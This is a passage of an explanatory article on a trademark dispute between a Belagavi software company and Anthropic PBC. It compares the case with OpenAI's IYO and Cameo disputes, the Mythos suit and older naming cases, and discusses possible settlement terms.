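OpenAI lost its first two rounds in similar disputes in California. Both claimants were much smaller companies that had used their names first, so these cases resemble Mulla's complaint more than the Indian cases do.

IYO, a company that left Google's research lab X in 2021, showed its ear-worn computer to the public in 2024. In May 2025 OpenAI announced it was buying io, a hardware company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive. The two names sound the same. IYO sued in June and said the announcement was hurting its fundraising. Within two weeks, a judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using "io" to market related products, and OpenAI took the announcement down. A federal appeals court upheld the order in December 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI told the trial court it had decided not to use "io" for its hardware.

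Cameo has sold personalized videos from celebrities since 2017. In September 2025 OpenAI launched a video app, Sora, with a feature called "cameo" that put users' likenesses into generated clips. Cameo sued at the end of October and obtained a temporary order by late November. OpenAI renamed the feature "characters". OpenAI argued that "cameo" is an ordinary word for a brief appearance, but the judge granted a longer injunction in February 2026, finding that the word suggested the feature rather than describing it. Anthropic PBC might try a similar argument about "anthropic", but that would be awkward because it has registered the word as its own trademark.

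American rulings don't bind the court in Belagavi, which has to follow only the Supreme Court of India and the Karnataka High Court. American courts recognize reverse confusion, but its place in Indian passing-off law is unsettled. Since 2020, an American statute has required judges to presume irreparable harm once a trademark owner shows it is likely to win. The Indian Act has no such rule, although Indian judges often reach a similar result.

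Practical differences matter as much. OpenAI was in its home state of California, and its lawyers contested both requests within weeks, whereas the plaintiff in Belagavi spent months getting its papers to the defendant. OpenAI also had little to lose by renaming one feature and an unreleased product line, while Anthropic PBC would be changing the whole company's name in India.

### The Mythos suit

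On 13 November 2026 a small software company filed a similar complaint against Anthropic PBC itself in a federal court in Virginia. The plaintiff, Global Printing, trades as Mythos and sells software that helps nonprofits communicate with donors. The company says it launched this platform in 2015, according to Ghosh (2026) in *Case Filed Against Claude Over Usage Of 'Mythos'*. It wants damages and an order stopping Anthropic PBC from calling an AI model Mythos. Anthropic PBC says it disagrees with the allegations and will defend itself "vigorously".

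In October the US trademark office had refused Anthropic PBC's applications to register "Claude Mythos" because of possible confusion with the existing brand. The refusal isn't final and doesn't decide the Virginia lawsuit. Neither bears on who first used "Anthropic" in India. The Virginia case is also about a product name, so an injunction there would be much easier to obey than one against the company's name.

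### What the comparisons suggest

| Dispute | Earlier user | Orders | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger King v the Iranis | In India, the Pune restaurant (1991-92); abroad, the chain (1954) | Restaurant restrained from 2012; suit dismissed in July 2024; restraint revived, then suspended in March 2025 | Appeal pending in May 2026 |
| Tesla v Tesla Power | Tesla (2006 in trade) | Interim injunction against Tesla Power | In force from November 2025, with the trial still to come |
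| IYO v OpenAI | IYO (product shown in 2024) | Temporary order against OpenAI in June 2025 | OpenAI dropped "io" for hardware in February 2026 |
| Cameo v OpenAI | Cameo (2017) | Temporary order in November 2025, longer injunction in February 2026 | OpenAI renamed the feature |

In three of these cases, the company that came first also got the interim order. The exception is the Pune restaurant, which was put under an injunction based on a claim the trial court later rejected. So an interim order doesn't reliably predict who will win, although it may decide how a business trades for a decade. For the same reason, the Belagavi plaintiff's failure to get one so far is only weak evidence of how the case will end. The wait is also not especially long by Indian standards, since Tesla waited a year and a half.

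OpenAI's experience suggests that a large company will give up a name quickly when it is new and cheap to replace. It is weak evidence of what a company would do about its main name. Burger King, whose main name was at stake, has been in court with two restaurants for fifteen years.

None of the four disputes has a reported settlement, but this is poor evidence that such cases rarely settle. Companies that settle before suing, or soon afterwards on confidential terms, don't produce court rulings for journalists to write about. Four well-known cases are also too few to estimate the odds in this one, especially when the same company was the defendant in two of them. None is an Indian case in which a small local company sued a much larger foreign company that arrived later, as in the Belagavi suit.

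### What a settlement could look like

Business Today reported in February that Mulla, the plaintiff's founder, was open to coexistence, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic drives strategic trademark dispute in India* describes coexistence as his company's preference. The company was still seeking an injunction in March, according to Asianet Newsable. No report says that Mulla has offered to sell the name or mentioned a price, or that Anthropic PBC has proposed terms.

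In a coexistence agreement, each company would promise to keep to its own field and to make its name easy to tell apart from the other's. The Belagavi company might always use "Anthropic Softwares" with its own logo, and Anthropic PBC might agree not to sell school administration software under the name. Each could link to the other's website and forward misdirected email. They could also drop their challenges to each other's trademarks, and Anthropic PBC could consent to the Belagavi company's pending registration.

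Such agreements can break down when a technology company grows. In 1981 Apple Computer paid Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, a reported $80,000 and agreed to stay out of the music business. After its computers began to play music, it paid a reported $26.5 million in a second settlement in 1991. Another lawsuit followed over the iTunes store, and in 2007 the computer company bought all the Apple trademarks and licensed some back to Apple Corps. Anthropic PBC already works in Indian schools, so it would probably refuse to promise to stay out of "education", and a narrower promise might not protect the plaintiff for long.

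A purchase would last longer. Anthropic PBC could buy the name, the pending trademark application and anthropic.in, and give the Belagavi company a year or two to rename itself. Its products already have their own names, so it could keep selling TrueGuide to the same schools. Alternatively, the company could sell the name and take a license to keep using it for those products.

The price of a settlement would depend heavily on the plaintiff's evidence. In 2012 Apple paid $60 million to settle with Proview, a struggling company that had the Chinese registrations for "iPad". Proview had already won in a Chinese trial court, and China generally gives trademark rights to whoever registers a name first. Anthropic Softwares has no reported registration and no injunction, so it would be unlikely to get a comparable sum. A few school contracts from before 2021 would improve its bargaining position.

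Tesla's talks with Tesla Power show how such negotiations can fail. By Tesla's account, the Indian company suggested a settlement in August 2022 but rejected Tesla's terms that October. In December Tesla said it wouldn't object to the name "TESOLA" for lead-acid batteries. It was still waiting for an answer in March 2023 when Tesla Power took out a full-page newspaper advertisement for electric two-wheelers. The two sides tried again after Tesla sued, and mediation was still under way in November 2024, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla vs. Tesla*, a year before the judge ruled.

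Anthropic PBC may also hesitate to pay because a quick payment could attract other claimants, and Global Printing is already suing it over another name. It could reduce that risk by keeping the terms confidential or by agreeing to coexist without payment. If the companies agree, they can ask the Belagavi judge to record the terms as a decree under Order XXIII, rule 3 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The plaintiff could then enforce Anthropic PBC's promises through the court without filing a new suit.
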